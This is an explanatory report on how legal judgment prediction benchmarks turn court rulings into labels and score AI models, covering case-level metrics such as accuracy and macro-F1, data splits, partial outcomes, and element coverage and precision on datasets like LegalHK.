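# Legal judgment prediction with AI: benchmarks, case-level and element-level metrics, and what they measure

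## What a model is asked to predict and how its answers are scored

Legal judgment prediction is the task of giving a court's decision from a description of the case. Researchers use the name even when the court has already ruled and the model only has to match the result. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces the task to the 1950s, when researchers tried to predict US Supreme Court rulings on the right to counsel from 26 factual elements. They used 14 cases to fit their equations and 14 to test them. Current systems read the case as ordinary text. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of decided cases, each with a description for the model and the court's outcome as the answer key. The survey counts 31 such datasets in six languages. What a score means depends on how the dataset's builders divided the judgment into a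 question and an answer, and on the fairly simple arithmetic used to score the model's answers.

### What a judgment contains

A civil case begins with a claim, in which the plaintiff (the party who sues) asks the court to order something, such as payment of a debt or the cancellation of a sale. Both sides then offer evidence, and the court uses it to decide what happened. The facts section of the judgment gives the court's account, so the "facts" in a benchmark are often a judge's summary rather than a record from before the trial. The court applies statutes or earlier decisions to the facts, gives its reasons and issues its orders.

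Statute sometimes fixes what a judgment must contain. China's Civil Procedure Law, as published by the National People's Congress (2015) and since amended, requires a judgment to set out the claims and the dispute, the facts found and the legal basis, the outcome and the costs, and the time limit and court for an appeal. Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) describe a similar order in Swiss judgments: an introduction that names the judges and parties, the facts, the "considerations" (the legal reasoning) and the rulings. Court clerks told them that, outside criminal law, the considerations take about 85% of the drafting time, the facts 10% and the outcome 5%. Their benchmark of 85,000 cases from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, therefore gives the model only the facts. A prediction from the finished considerations would probably be more accurate, but it would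 come after most of the drafting was done.

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LegalHK, its dataset of 58,130 Hong Kong cases. A shirt manufacturer in financial trouble had sold its quota rights for 330,000 shirts to another company for $5,500. The manufacturer's liquidator asked the court to set the sale aside. Two experts valued the rights at $50,000 to $55,000. The parties disputed whether the sale was at arm's length (on terms that unconnected parties would reach) and whether the price was a gross undervalue. The court found that the two companies were close business associates, but it found no material misrepresentation and did not consider the bargain unconscionable. It refused to set the sale aside, discharged an injunction and made an order on costs. Each of these orders is a judgment element, which is a separate order or finding in a judgment. LegalHK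 also records a single label, "reject", for the whole case.

For criminal cases, Cui and colleagues list the items to predict as the applicable articles of law, the charge and the prison term. A prison term is a number, so a scorer can measure how far the model's answer is from the actual term instead of marking it right or wrong. Support-or-reject answers suit civil claims better, though Shi and colleagues also report them for CMDL, a dataset of Chinese criminal cases.

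The prediction task also depends on the level of the court. A trial court establishes the facts and decides the claim, while an appeal court reviews another court's decision. According to Niklaus and colleagues, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court hears only the most controversial cases and often looks for wrong reasoning in small parts of the earlier ruling. "Dismissal" there means that the lower court's ruling stands, whichever side won it. Shi and colleagues left Hong Kong's two appeal courts out of LegalHK because the case descriptions in those judgments are often abbreviated and incomplete. Scores on Swiss appeals and Hong Kong trials therefore measure performance on rather different tasks, even if both are reported as "accuracy".

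### From many orders to one answer

In Shi and colleagues' formal definition of the task, a case *c* consists of the plaintiff's claim and a description of the facts. The model produces reasoning steps *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then judgments *j*₁ to *j*ₘ, which should cover every item the court ruled on, and finally a decision *d*, which is 1 if the model supports the claim and 0 if it rejects it. In many benchmarks, the model has to produce only *d*.

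Researchers have to construct the label *d* from real judgments. The Swiss decisions had six labels: approval, partial approval, dismissal, partial dismissal, inadmissible (the appeal has a formal defect or the court lacks jurisdiction) and write-off (the case has become redundant, for instance after a settlement). Niklaus and colleagues considered only the main request in each case. They removed cases in which the court had approved some parts of that request and dismissed others. They also removed inadmissible and written-off cases, because the reasons for those outcomes do not appear in the facts. They then converted partial outcomes into full ones. These steps reduced the dataset from about 141,600 decisions to 85,268. The resulting task is cleaner, but easier than predicting outcomes across the court's full docket, because it leaves out mixed outcomes and treats the remaining partial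 wins as complete ones.

Other datasets include more than two outcomes. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, keeps "partially granted" as a third class for Ukrainian civil and commercial cases. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, add settlement, which ended 34% of the 102,721 US civil cases in their sample. A model that can only answer "support" or "reject" cannot predict these outcomes correctly.

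A classifier takes in a text and picks one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. The Swiss study used classifiers built on BERT, a text encoder from 2018. BERT's standard version reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and more than half of the fact sections were longer than that. A large language model writes text instead, which can include reasons and draft orders, so the scorer has to find the answer in that text. If the model concludes that the claim "succeeds in part", the scorer also needs a rule for turning that into 0 or 1, and the choice of rule can change the score.

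*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates decision tasks from generation tasks. For decisions, evaluators count how many answers match the reference answers. For generated text, they measure its similarity to a reference answer, ask people to assess it, or use a model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's text. Legal judgment prediction with a large language model needs both kinds of scoring because *d* is a decision, while the orders and the reasons are text.

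### Training cases, test cases and dates

Researchers split a benchmark into three sets of cases. The model learns from the training set, which includes the outcomes. Researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and they hold back the test set until the end to calculate the published score. Shi and colleagues used 50% of their cases for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. A large language model can also answer the test cases from a prompt, without training on the benchmark.

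A random split ignores dates, so a model may train on a judgment from 2019 and be tested on one from 2012. A chronological split puts the oldest cases in the training set and the newest in the test set. Niklaus and colleagues tested on cases from 2017 to 2020 and trained on cases from earlier years. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a benchmark on the sums that the European Court of Human Rights awards for non-financial harm, orders its judgments by date and uses the first 70% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% (2,897 judgments) for testing. Lera and colleagues apply stricter rules. They train on the 80% of lawsuits that began earliest, and for each forecast they use only documents from before the date of the filing that records how the case ended. Their system compares a case only with similar ones that ended before it began.

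Evidence from outside law suggests that the choice of split can change the score substantially, though the size of the effect varies a good deal. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with fresh samples on seven language tasks and concluded that random splits give overly optimistic estimates. The gap was largest on a task that involved detecting whether two words in a sentence had been swapped. A BERT model made 80% fewer errors than random guessing under a random split, but 45% fewer on new text from similar sources. The gap could be small when the new sample differed mainly in date. A news classifier scored 68% under a random split and 62% on headlines from the last year of the collection.

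The best evidence here for court decisions comes from Ovcharov, who trained four text encoders on Ukrainian judgments from 2008 to 2013 and tested them on judgments from 2022 to 2026. Their macro-F1, a score defined below, fell by between 11.2 and 27.2 points. The largest drop was from 68.2 to 41.0, and random guessing among three equally common outcomes would score about 33. When trained on the later judgments instead, three of the four encoders did slightly better on the earlier judgments than when trained on earlier ones. A random split gives a model this advantage because it mixes later judgments into the training set.

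Ovcharov deliberately chose periods separated by upheaval, though, including a war and new criminal provisions, and the encoders he tested are small and of an older generation than today's language models. The drift can be slight in calmer conditions, and the Swiss models lost only about two points of macro-F1 over the four test years. (Ovcharov lists the Swiss benchmark among those with random splits, but it is split by date.) Even a careful chronological split cannot guarantee that a large language model was not trained on the outcome of a test judgment, if that judgment was online before the model's training cutoff.

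### Accuracy, F1 and the constant-answer baseline

With two possible answers, every test case falls into one of four groups. If "support" is the class of interest, a true positive (TP) is a claim that both model and court support, and a false positive (FP) is one that the model supports and the court rejects. A false negative (FN) is a claim that the court supports and the model rejects. A true negative (TN) is a claim that both reject. The standard scores follow from these counts:

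- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- macro-F1 = (F1 on "support" + F1 on "reject") / 2
- constant-answer baseline = cases with the most common outcome / all cases

Case-level accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's single answer matches the court's. For the outcome "support", precision is the share of the model's "support" predictions that match the court's decision, and recall is the share of court-supported claims that the model also labels "support". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. A precision of 100% with a recall of 10% gives an F1 of only 18%. F1 for "reject" is calculated the same way, with "reject" in place of "support". Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare outcome counts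 as much as a common one. The constant-answer baseline is the accuracy of a program that always predicts the most common outcome.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the court rejects 60 and supports 40. One program always predicts rejection, and another always predicts support. A third reads the cases and correctly predicts 25 of the supports and 45 of the rejections. It wrongly predicts support in 15 cases and rejection in the other 15.

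| | Accuracy | F1 on "support" | F1 on "reject" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects | 60% | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Always supports | 40% | 57.1% | 0% | 28.6% |
| Reads the cases | 70% | 62.5% | 75% | 68.8% |

The model that reads the cases has a precision and recall of 25/40 on "support", so its F1 is 62.5%. On "reject", both are 45/60, so its F1 is 75%. The program that always rejects also has an F1 of 75% on "reject", with a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%. A paper that reported only F1 on "reject" would rank the two equally.

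The model's 70% accuracy is only 10 points above what always rejecting the claim would score, and it doesn't show that the model missed 15 of the 40 successful claims. F1 on "support" counts those misses but ignores the 45 true rejections, and always answering "support" scores 57.1%, not far below the model's 62.5%. Macro-F1 separates the three programs best, but it doesn't correspond to a count of cases, so a reader cannot tell from 68.8% how many litigants would have received a wrong answer. With a sample this small, the model's advantage over always rejecting could also be due to chance. The model gains 25 cases and loses 15, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

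The Swiss results show the same thing on a real benchmark. In the German-language test set, the court dismissed 80% of the appeals. Always answering "dismissal" scored 80.3% on micro-F1, which pools all cases and equals accuracy when each case has exactly one label, but only 44.5% on macro-F1. The best BERT classifier scored 77.1% on micro-F1 and 68.5% on macro-F1. Across all three languages, every trained model beat the constant answer on macro-F1 but none did on micro-F1, which is why Niklaus and colleagues preferred macro-F1. Those classifiers date from 2021 and no longer show what AI can do, but imbalanced classes still affect the two scores in the same way.

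On LegalHK, Shi and colleagues report an accuracy of 61.59% and a case-level F1 of 21.05% for LLAMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. The F1 must be for a single class, because macro-F1 cannot fall below about 38% with two classes and that accuracy. The paper does not specify which class. Correct predictions of that class made up only about 5% of all cases, so nearly all of the model's correct predictions were of the other class.

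The baseline depends on which outcomes are included. In the sample of Lera and colleagues, plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled the rest, so always answering "plaintiff loss" is right 44% of the time. If settlements are left out, the same answer is right in two thirds of the cases, although the method of prediction is no better. Accuracy has to be calculated as the share of cases predicted correctly, especially when the list of outcomes is long. Cui and colleagues give a formula that adds up true negatives over all categories. If this formula is taken literally, a model that named the wrong charge every time would score 99% on a dataset with 202 possible charges and one charge per case, because it would still have correctly not named the other 200 wrong charges.

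A case-level score, even a well-chosen one, is the same whether the model gave its answer a probability of 51% or 99%. Checking those probabilities means measuring calibration, which is how closely they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Case-level scores also leave out the sum awarded, the order on costs and the reasons.

Researchers disagree about the value of such scores. Some defend agreement with courts as the proper test because the court's ruling binds the parties. Others want to give credit for each part of the judgment, using element coverage (the share of the court's judgment elements that appear in the model's output) and element precision (the share of elements in the output that agree with the ruling). Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues object in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights* (2021) that most studies that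 claim to predict decisions only classify judgments courts have already made. Still others argue that agreement with a court is not the same as legal soundness, since a model can reach the legally correct answer through flawed or invalid steps, as Hu and colleagues point out.

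## The case for scoring models by agreement with courts

A court's ruling is on record and binds the parties, whatever anyone else thinks of its reasoning. For the researchers who build benchmarks, that makes it a better answer key than an expert's opinion. In *ILDC for CJPE*, Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) removed the decisions from 56 judgments of the Supreme Court of India and asked five legal experts to predict them. Pairs of experts gave the same answer in 86% to 95% of the cases, so the other four could have disputed any one expert's answer key.

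Court decisions are also easy to turn into labels. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, labelled 2,676,075 Chinese criminal cases with regular expressions, which are search patterns that pick out set phrases. Manual annotation is far slower. For *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), an Indian dataset, ten law students spent a year and a half marking the factual passages in judgments, at about 30 judgments a week each.

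Once the labels exist, researchers can test every model on the same cases. Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021), in *LexGLUE*, complained that papers on the same legal task used different measures, and that companies issued press releases about high-performing systems with almost no independent evaluation. They combined seven English-language datasets into one public benchmark, which other researchers could reuse when a new type of model appeared. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023) describes testing ChatGPT on up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with a budget of at most $50. Researchers have also kept using ILDC, the Indian dataset that Malik and colleagues built. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) calls it the standard benchmark for Indian legal language processing, and *Vichara* (2026) tests a newer system on ILDC's 56 expert-annotated cases.

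Agreement scores can show progress only if the test stays fixed. Malik and colleagues' best model had an accuracy of 78%, and *Falkor-IRAC* reports an F1 of about 90% on judgment prediction for a later model, INLegalLlama. But *Falkor-IRAC* doesn't specify the test cases, and accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the 12-point difference doesn't measure progress.

### From Holmes to the first large studies

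The remaining argument is that lawyers forecast decisions for a living. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes wrote that the legal profession exists because judges command the force of the state, and people pay lawyers to tell them when they risk facing it. He asked readers to take the view of a "bad man" who cares nothing for legal principles but wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do. Holmes agreed with him and defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture for the essay's centenary, calls this Holmes's prediction theory of law.

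If Holmes's theory is right, a model's agreement with courts directly measures legal knowledge in the only sense he thought mattered to a client, the ability to predict rulings. A benchmark should then treat a court's ruling as the correct answer even when the court was mistaken, because the ruling still binds the client.

But Holmes was writing about advice given before a ruling, so the defence applies to a benchmark only to the extent that its inputs resemble what a lawyer would have at that point. It also suits lawyers better than judges, because a lawyer's client wants to know what the judge will do, whereas the judge needs reasons for a decision, which a forecast doesn't provide.

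In 1963, Lawlor wrote in the *American Bar Association Journal* that he expected computers to one day analyse and predict court decisions. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) opens with this forecast. Lawlor thought that reliable prediction would require a scientific understanding of how the law and the facts affect judges. The two best-known studies of the 2010s looked for statistical patterns in past decisions without such an understanding.

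Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, predicted about 28,000 decisions of the US Supreme Court from 1816 to 2015. Their model used coded variables rather than the text of the cases. These included the issue, the court the case came from, the direction of that court's decision and the identity of each justice. The researchers added running statistics, such as how often a justice had voted to reverse in the past. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted each justice's vote, and the model predicted a reversal if a majority of those votes were to reverse. For each annual term, the researchers trained the model only on earlier terms.

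Katz and colleagues' model correctly predicted 70.2% of US Supreme Court case outcomes. The court reversed in about 40% of the cases, so always predicting "not reverse" would have scored about 60%. Katz and colleagues compared the model with a harder baseline, which predicted the most common outcome over the previous ten terms and scored 67.5%. They chose the ten-term window because it worked well on the same data, which gave the baseline an unfair advantage. The model's 2.7-point lead is therefore small but probably real. However, the model correctly predicted only half of the reversals. In the most recent years, under Chief Justice Roberts, its performance fell relative to both the ten-term baseline and always predicting "reverse".

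Almost all of the inputs were available before the decision. The exception is the time between oral argument and ruling, which isn't final until the day of the ruling. Katz and colleagues reply that a forecaster could update this number while the case is pending. That is fair, but the 70.2% then describes a forecast revised until the last day, rather than one made when the court accepts the case.

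Aletras and colleagues instead used the text of 584 European Court of Human Rights judgments on Article 3 (torture and degrading treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private and family life) of the European Convention. They labelled each case by whether the court found a violation of the article, and selected equal numbers of each outcome, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The inputs were the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases, plus 30 "topics", clusters of phrases that occur in similar contexts. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that gives each feature a weight for or against a violation, on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held back.

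The best combination, topics plus the section on the circumstances of the case, averaged 79%. The circumstances section alone gave 76%, and the legal arguments section gave only 62%. Aletras and colleagues saw some support here for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case rather than to legal rules. This support is weak because about three fifths of the cases had no separate legal arguments section for the classifier to use.

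Accuracies of 79% for the European court and 70.2% for the American one do not show that the European court is more predictable. The first figure is 29 points above its baseline, and the second is 2.7 points above a much stronger baseline. The European cases were also chosen to split evenly between outcomes, and their text comes from the finished judgments.

### How judgments become labels

Later benchmarks are larger, and each turns judgments into labels differently. The most recent of the five below is *AnnoCaseLaw*, for which Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025) at Oxford had law students annotate US negligence cases.

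| Benchmark | Courts | Cases | Input | Label | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | Chinese criminal courts | 2,676,075 | Facts | Law articles (183), charge (202), prison term | Accuracy, macro-precision, macro-recall |
| LexGLUE, human rights tasks | European Court of Human Rights | About 11,000 | Facts | Articles violated (Task A) or allegedly violated (Task B), out of 10 | Micro-F1, macro-F1 |
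| ILDC | Supreme Court of India | 34,816 | Judgment without the decision | Accepted or rejected | Accuracy |
| Swiss-Judgment-Prediction | Swiss Federal Supreme Court | 85,268 | Facts | Approval or dismissal | Micro-F1, macro-F1 |
| AnnoCaseLaw | Mostly appeal and supreme courts of three US states | 471 | Facts and earlier proceedings, with or without precedents and legal reasoning | Affirm, reverse or mixed | Class-weighted F1 |

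For the CAIL2018 dataset, Xiao and colleagues kept only cases with a single defendant and dropped charges that occurred fewer than 30 times. Of the 202 remaining charges, the ten most common cover 79% of the cases and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. A neural network predicted the charge with 97.6% accuracy, but its macro-recall (recall averaged over all charges, weighted equally) was only 21.4%. A support vector machine had a lower accuracy, 94.0%, but a macro-recall of 56.2%. The network would therefore make fewer mistakes over a court's whole caseload, while the support vector machine would be right more often for defendants with unusual charges. Xiao and colleagues also scored predicted prison terms by accuracy, which ignores the size of an error, and the best result was 78.2%.

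Those classifiers are from 2018, but a related test of models from late 2025 suggests that similar charges can still cause trouble. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into Chinese criminal judgments, for example by swapping the charge for one easily confused with it, and asked language models to find and repair them. With the court's original ruling as the answer key, Qwen3-Max corrected the charge 74.1% of the time and GPT-5.1 50.9%. These figures don't compare directly with the 97.6%, because the task is not judgment prediction and the researchers chose the confusions to be difficult.

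In Task A of LexGLUE, a model reads the facts of a case and predicts which articles of the European Convention the court found violated, if any. Chalkidis and colleagues reduced the 66 articles to the ten that a state can violate and that depend on the facts of the case. If the court finds violations of Articles 3 and 8 and the model names Articles 3 and 6, the model has one true positive, one false positive and one false negative, so its F1 for the case is 50%. The same answer would be correct if the question were only whether there was any violation, and wrong if the whole list had to match.

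In Task B, the model lists the articles that the applicant *alleged* were violated, so it could get every answer right without predicting who won. The best micro-F1 in 2021 was 80.4% on Task B and 71.2% on Task A, so a paper's "human rights" score depends on which task it used. LexGLUE also contains US Supreme Court opinions, but these are labeled by subject area, such as criminal procedure or civil rights, so an average over the whole benchmark doesn't measure judgment prediction.

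ILDC and the Swiss benchmark both label appeals as allowed or dismissed, and either outcome can favour either side of the original dispute. A model given only the facts therefore also has to infer what the lower court decided. Sesodia and colleagues include the earlier proceedings in the input for this reason. However, the label still has two meanings in their dataset, because in 26 cases from the Illinois Claims Court, which is not an appeal court, "affirm" means that the court accepted the claim.

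The same label can also be much easier to predict in one area of law than in another, which a single score for the benchmark does not show. In the German-language Swiss cases, the court approved about 21% of appeals in both penal and public law. The best type of classifier that Niklaus and colleagues tested had a macro-F1 of 82.6% in penal law and 53.7% in public law, which is only slightly better than guessing. Legal experts told them that Swiss penal case law is more uniform. Clerks also spend more of their drafting time on the facts in penal cases, which may give the model more useful information.

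### Partial success

Courts often grant part of what a party asks for. A plaintiff who claims $100,000 may receive $95,000 or $5,000, and neither "support" nor "reject" describes both results well. The rule that a benchmark's builders choose for such cases can change a model's score substantially.

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, the court fully supports 30, partly supports 30 and dismisses 40. A model that can only answer "support" or "reject" gets all the fully supported and dismissed claims right. It answers "support" for 15 of the partly supported claims and "reject" for the other 15.

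| Rule for partial success | Constant-answer baseline | The model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as support | 60% | 85% |
| Counts as rejection | 70% | 85% |
| Left out of the benchmark | 57% | 100% |
| A separate third label | 40% | 70% |

The model gives the same answers throughout, but its accuracy ranges from 70% to 100%, and its lead over the baseline from 15 to 43 points.

Real benchmarks use several of these rules. Malik and colleagues label a case with several appeals "accepted" if the court accepted even one of them, and *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* extends this to any part of an appeal. The rule seems to push labels towards acceptance. In the expert-annotated part of the TathyaNyaya data, accepted cases make up 48% of the training set without the cases that have several decisions and 55% with them, although the added cases may differ in other ways too. The Swiss benchmark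 leaves out mixed outcomes and rounds the other partial ones up or down. Katz and colleagues label votes that fit neither "affirm" nor "reverse" as "other" and leave these out when counting the votes in a case.

The alternative is a three-way label, such as the "support", "partially support" and "reject" values that Cui and colleagues describe for civil claims. The "mixed" label in AnnoCaseLaw serves the same purpose for appeals. A three-way label keeps partial wins in the benchmark and stops a model from getting credit for calling them full wins. It also makes the task harder, but reflects what courts do more accurately.

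A third label solves only part of the problem, since the $95,000 award and the $5,000 award are now both "partial". The usual metrics also ignore the order of the labels, so confusing a full win with a partial one is penalized as heavily as confusing it with a dismissal.

The choice of metric can undo much of the benefit of adding a "mixed" label. Sesodia and colleagues use class-weighted F1, which weights each label by how common it is, and only 65 of their 471 cases are "mixed". Suppose a model answered "affirm" in all 65 of those cases and was right in all the others. Based on the paper's outcome counts by court, its class-weighted F1 would be 80%, although it never recognised a mixed outcome. Its macro-F1 would be 63%. Macro-F1 seems the better choice for a benchmark that adds a third label because partial success matters. LegalHK, the Hong Kong dataset, goes further than a third label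 and records the separate orders in each judgment.

### What the builders claim for their scores

Most researchers who build these models hope they will help overloaded courts. Aletras and colleagues suggest that the European Court of Human Rights could use such a system to find applications with a likely violation and deal with them sooner. Malik and colleagues point to India's backlog of cases and imagine a system that suggests an outcome to the judge. Katz and colleagues instead note that Supreme Court decisions can move share prices, so even a modest gain in accuracy could be worth a lot of money.

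Their claims about the scores themselves are narrower. Katz and colleagues say their model beats simple rules across two centuries of cases and can be applied to future ones, and they offer it as a baseline for others to improve on. Xiao and colleagues conclude from the low macro-recall that the task is still hard, especially predicting prison terms. Chalkidis and colleagues use their scores to compare models and find that encoders trained on legal text do somewhat better overall than general ones.

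Malik and colleagues compare their model's score of 78% with the experts' average of 94%. The model was tested on 1,517 cases and the experts on only 56 of those, so the gap is approximate, but it does show that the text contained more information about the outcome than the model could use. Malik and colleagues also deliberately made the task harder by hiding the judges' names, because the experts had warned that a judge's identity can be a strong clue to the outcome. Katz and colleagues instead used each justice's voting record. The prediction theory supports this, since a good lawyer would also want to know who is on the bench. But there is good reason to leave judges' identities out of a benchmark meant to test how well a model applies the law to the facts.

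The disclaimers are mostly about how the systems and data should be used. Malik and colleagues want systems that "augment humans and not replace them". Niklaus and colleagues write that they are not trying to produce a "robot lawyer". Sesodia and colleagues restrict their dataset to research and warn against using it for legal advice or real decisions.

Some developers of these models also acknowledge the limits of their results. Aletras and colleagues had no access to the applications submitted to the court, and they call the published judgments a "crude" proxy for them. They add that their cases are a small and unusual selection. In 2015 the court ruled on the merits in 891 judgments and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, which do not appear in the data. A system for sorting incoming applications would therefore mostly handle the kinds of cases that this model was not trained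 on.

Chalkidis and colleagues expect labels from official records to be highly reliable, but they did not have lawyers check a sample, so they cannot give an error rate. They also have no human score to compare with the models' scores.

Sesodia and colleagues are the most sceptical about earlier results. They argue that many datasets make the task unrealistically easy, and they present the low scores on their own dataset as a sign that it is a better test. Given only the facts and the earlier proceedings, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had class-weighted F1 scores of 42% to 48%, compared with about 33% for always answering "affirm" on the full dataset. When the models could also read the precedents and the judge's application of the law to the facts, they scored 65% to 70%. All three models are now several generations old, so these early 2025 results are weak evidence about current systems.

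## The case for scoring each part of a judgment: element coverage and element precision

*ASP2LJ* (2025), a paper on simulating Chinese trials with language models, includes a sample judgment with three orders. The defendant must repay a loan of 200,000 yuan, pay 6% annual interest for 22 months (about 22,000 yuan) and bear the costs of the case. On a support-or-reject benchmark, the correct answer is "support", so a model that would have awarded 10,000 yuan without interest also gets full marks, even though the lender would receive over 200,000 yuan less than the court ordered. Supporters of element scoring therefore want to check each order separately. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) adds the objection that benchmarks ignore which issues the model considered.

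Checking each order is harder than checking one label. In most criminal cases, a program can pick out the charge, prison term and fine and compare them with the court's. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that civil judgments vary too much for this, because they can involve different claims, several liable parties and several kinds of remedy. Comparing the texts for similarity doesn't work either, since orders to repay 200,000 yuan and 10,000 yuan differ by a single number. *AgentsCourt* (2024) describes an early solution in which GPT-4 counted the matching and non-matching points in 280 Chinese civil and administrative cases.

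Shi and colleagues applied the same idea to a much larger set of cases in 2025. They published element scores next to case-level scores for 22 systems, including their own, LegalReasoner, so readers can compare the two directly.

### LegalHK and CMDL

To build LegalHK, Shi and colleagues collected 185,495 Hong Kong cases from 1900 to 2023 and kept 58,130. They shortened each document to between a third and a half of its length and had GPT-4 extract the claim, the facts, the disputed points, the court's reasoning and a list of its orders. They then dropped cases missing the claim, the disputes or the judgment. GPT-4 also added facts it found in the court's reasoning, which affects how hard the task is.

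The list of orders is the answer key for the element scores. GPT-4 also assigned the support-or-reject label. Its prompt has no rule for partial success, so a partial win could get either label.

*HKJudge* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises LegalHK for relying on GPT-4 with only partial expert review and for leaving out the appeal courts. For the paper's own dataset, ten graduate students in legal linguistics labelled every sentence in 4,000 Hong Kong judgments. Their labels are probably more reliable than LegalHK's, but all the cases are criminal, so the dataset can't replace LegalHK as an answer key for civil orders.

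The second dataset, CMDL, contains Chinese criminal cases, many with several defendants. Shi and colleagues write that they filtered it from 699,263 cases to 393,945. But *LegalGraphRAG* (2026) gives 393,945 as the size of CMDL itself, so Shi and colleagues' own filtering seems to have removed nothing.

The meaning of "support" is also unclear in a criminal case, which has no plaintiff's claim. It can't simply mean a conviction. If it did, always answering "support" would be right almost every time, because Chinese courts acquit very few defendants, yet the best system in the paper is right in only 77% of the cases. Other researchers use CMDL differently. *LegalEvolver* (2026), for example, reports accuracy and macro-F1 for each prediction task on 2,000 CMDL cases. The LegalHK results are easier to interpret, and most of what follows is about them.

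### How LegalReasoner reaches a judgment

LegalReasoner consists of two fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. One copy, the reasoner, first lists the dispute points, the questions that the parties disagree on and the court has to decide. It then works through them in steps, and the other copy, the verifier, scores each step.

Shi and colleagues trained the verifier on steps that they had rated in three ways. For the first two ratings, they used GPT-4 to assess whether a step fitted the facts and the law, and whether it brought the reasoning closer to a judgment. For the third, they had a model complete the reasoning several times from that step and counted how often it reached the court's decision. Each step's score was the lowest of its three ratings, so a high rating elsewhere could not make up for contradicting the evidence.

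When a step scores below 0.5, the system assigns the error to one of eight types and applies a matching correction. It might look up a statute, trace a conclusion back to the facts or recalculate compensation with a short program. In one example, a woman sued Hong Kong's railway operator after slipping in a station. LegalReasoner at first treated the operator as liable even without fault. It then retrieved the relevant ordinance, which requires only reasonable care, and dismissed the claim with costs. On 160 hand-labelled steps, the verifier correctly judged whether the step was sound 85.7% of the time.

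### The two scores on the shirt-quota case

The element scores are close relatives of recall and precision:

- element coverage = court's judgment elements that appear in the output / all of the court's judgment elements
- element precision = elements in the output that agree with the ruling / all elements in the output

The judgment in the case of V-Tex, a shirt manufacturer whose liquidator wanted to undo a sale, has three elements: the refusal to set the sale aside, the discharge of the injunction and the order on costs. The table shows the scores of four hypothetical answers.

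| Model's answer | Case-level answer | Element coverage | Element precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Claim rejected" | Right | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| Refuses to set the sale aside, keeps the injunction in force, makes the court's costs order | Right | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Sets the sale aside, discharges the injunction, makes the court's costs order | Wrong | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All three of the court's orders, plus an award of damages | Right | 3/3 | 3/4 |

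The answer "claim rejected" has perfect precision because everything in it is correct, but it covers only one of the three orders. The second answer covers two, but its precision is lower because one of its orders is wrong. If only one metric were used, a model could score well on precision by writing very little, or on coverage by listing every possible order.

The second and third answers have the same element scores, even though the third gets the main question wrong and has the liquidator winning when the court ruled against him. Element scores are therefore useful alongside case-level accuracy but a poor replacement for it.

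To get one figure for a whole benchmark, a scorer can average the scores of individual cases or pool the elements from all cases. Suppose a model covers the only order in one case and three of nine orders in another. The case average is 67%, but the pooled coverage is 4/10, or 40%. Pooling gives more weight to judgments with more elements. *AgentsCourt* reports pooled scores, whereas Shi and colleagues don't specify which method they used.

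### What counts as an element

Judgments don't come divided into elements, and a model's score depends on how they are divided. In the loan example, the interest order contains a rate, a start date and an end date. A model that gets only the end date wrong scores zero for the order if these count as one element, and two thirds if they count as three.

*ASP2LJ*, for example, leaves this decision to a model. It uses one prompt to have GPT-4o turn a judgment into a list of results, and another to have it mark each result 0 or 1 against a candidate's answer. The sample list for the loan judgment includes the repayment and the interest but omits the order on costs. An answer with the right interest and the wrong repayment therefore scores 1/2. With costs on the list, the same answer would score 2/3 if it also got the costs right and 1/3 if it left them out.

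Such choices may have a large effect. *AgentsCourt* and *ASP2LJ* both report results for the same version of GPT-4 on the same benchmark, with F1 calculated from the precision and recall of the points in civil and administrative judgments. The two scores are close for first-instance cases (46.5% and 47.6%) but far apart for appeals (40.9% and 73.7%). The ranking of systems also changes. On appeals, the earlier paper's trial simulator beat GPT-4 by about 5 points in that paper but lost to it by about 17 points in the later one. The two teams may also have given the tested models different instructions, so grading may not explain the whole difference. Still, readers should be wary of comparing element scores between papers.

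Leaving out routine costs orders makes sense because Hong Kong courts usually make the losing side pay the winner's costs. A model that has predicted the winner can therefore add the costs order without further legal analysis, so scoring the order amounts to counting the main ruling twice.

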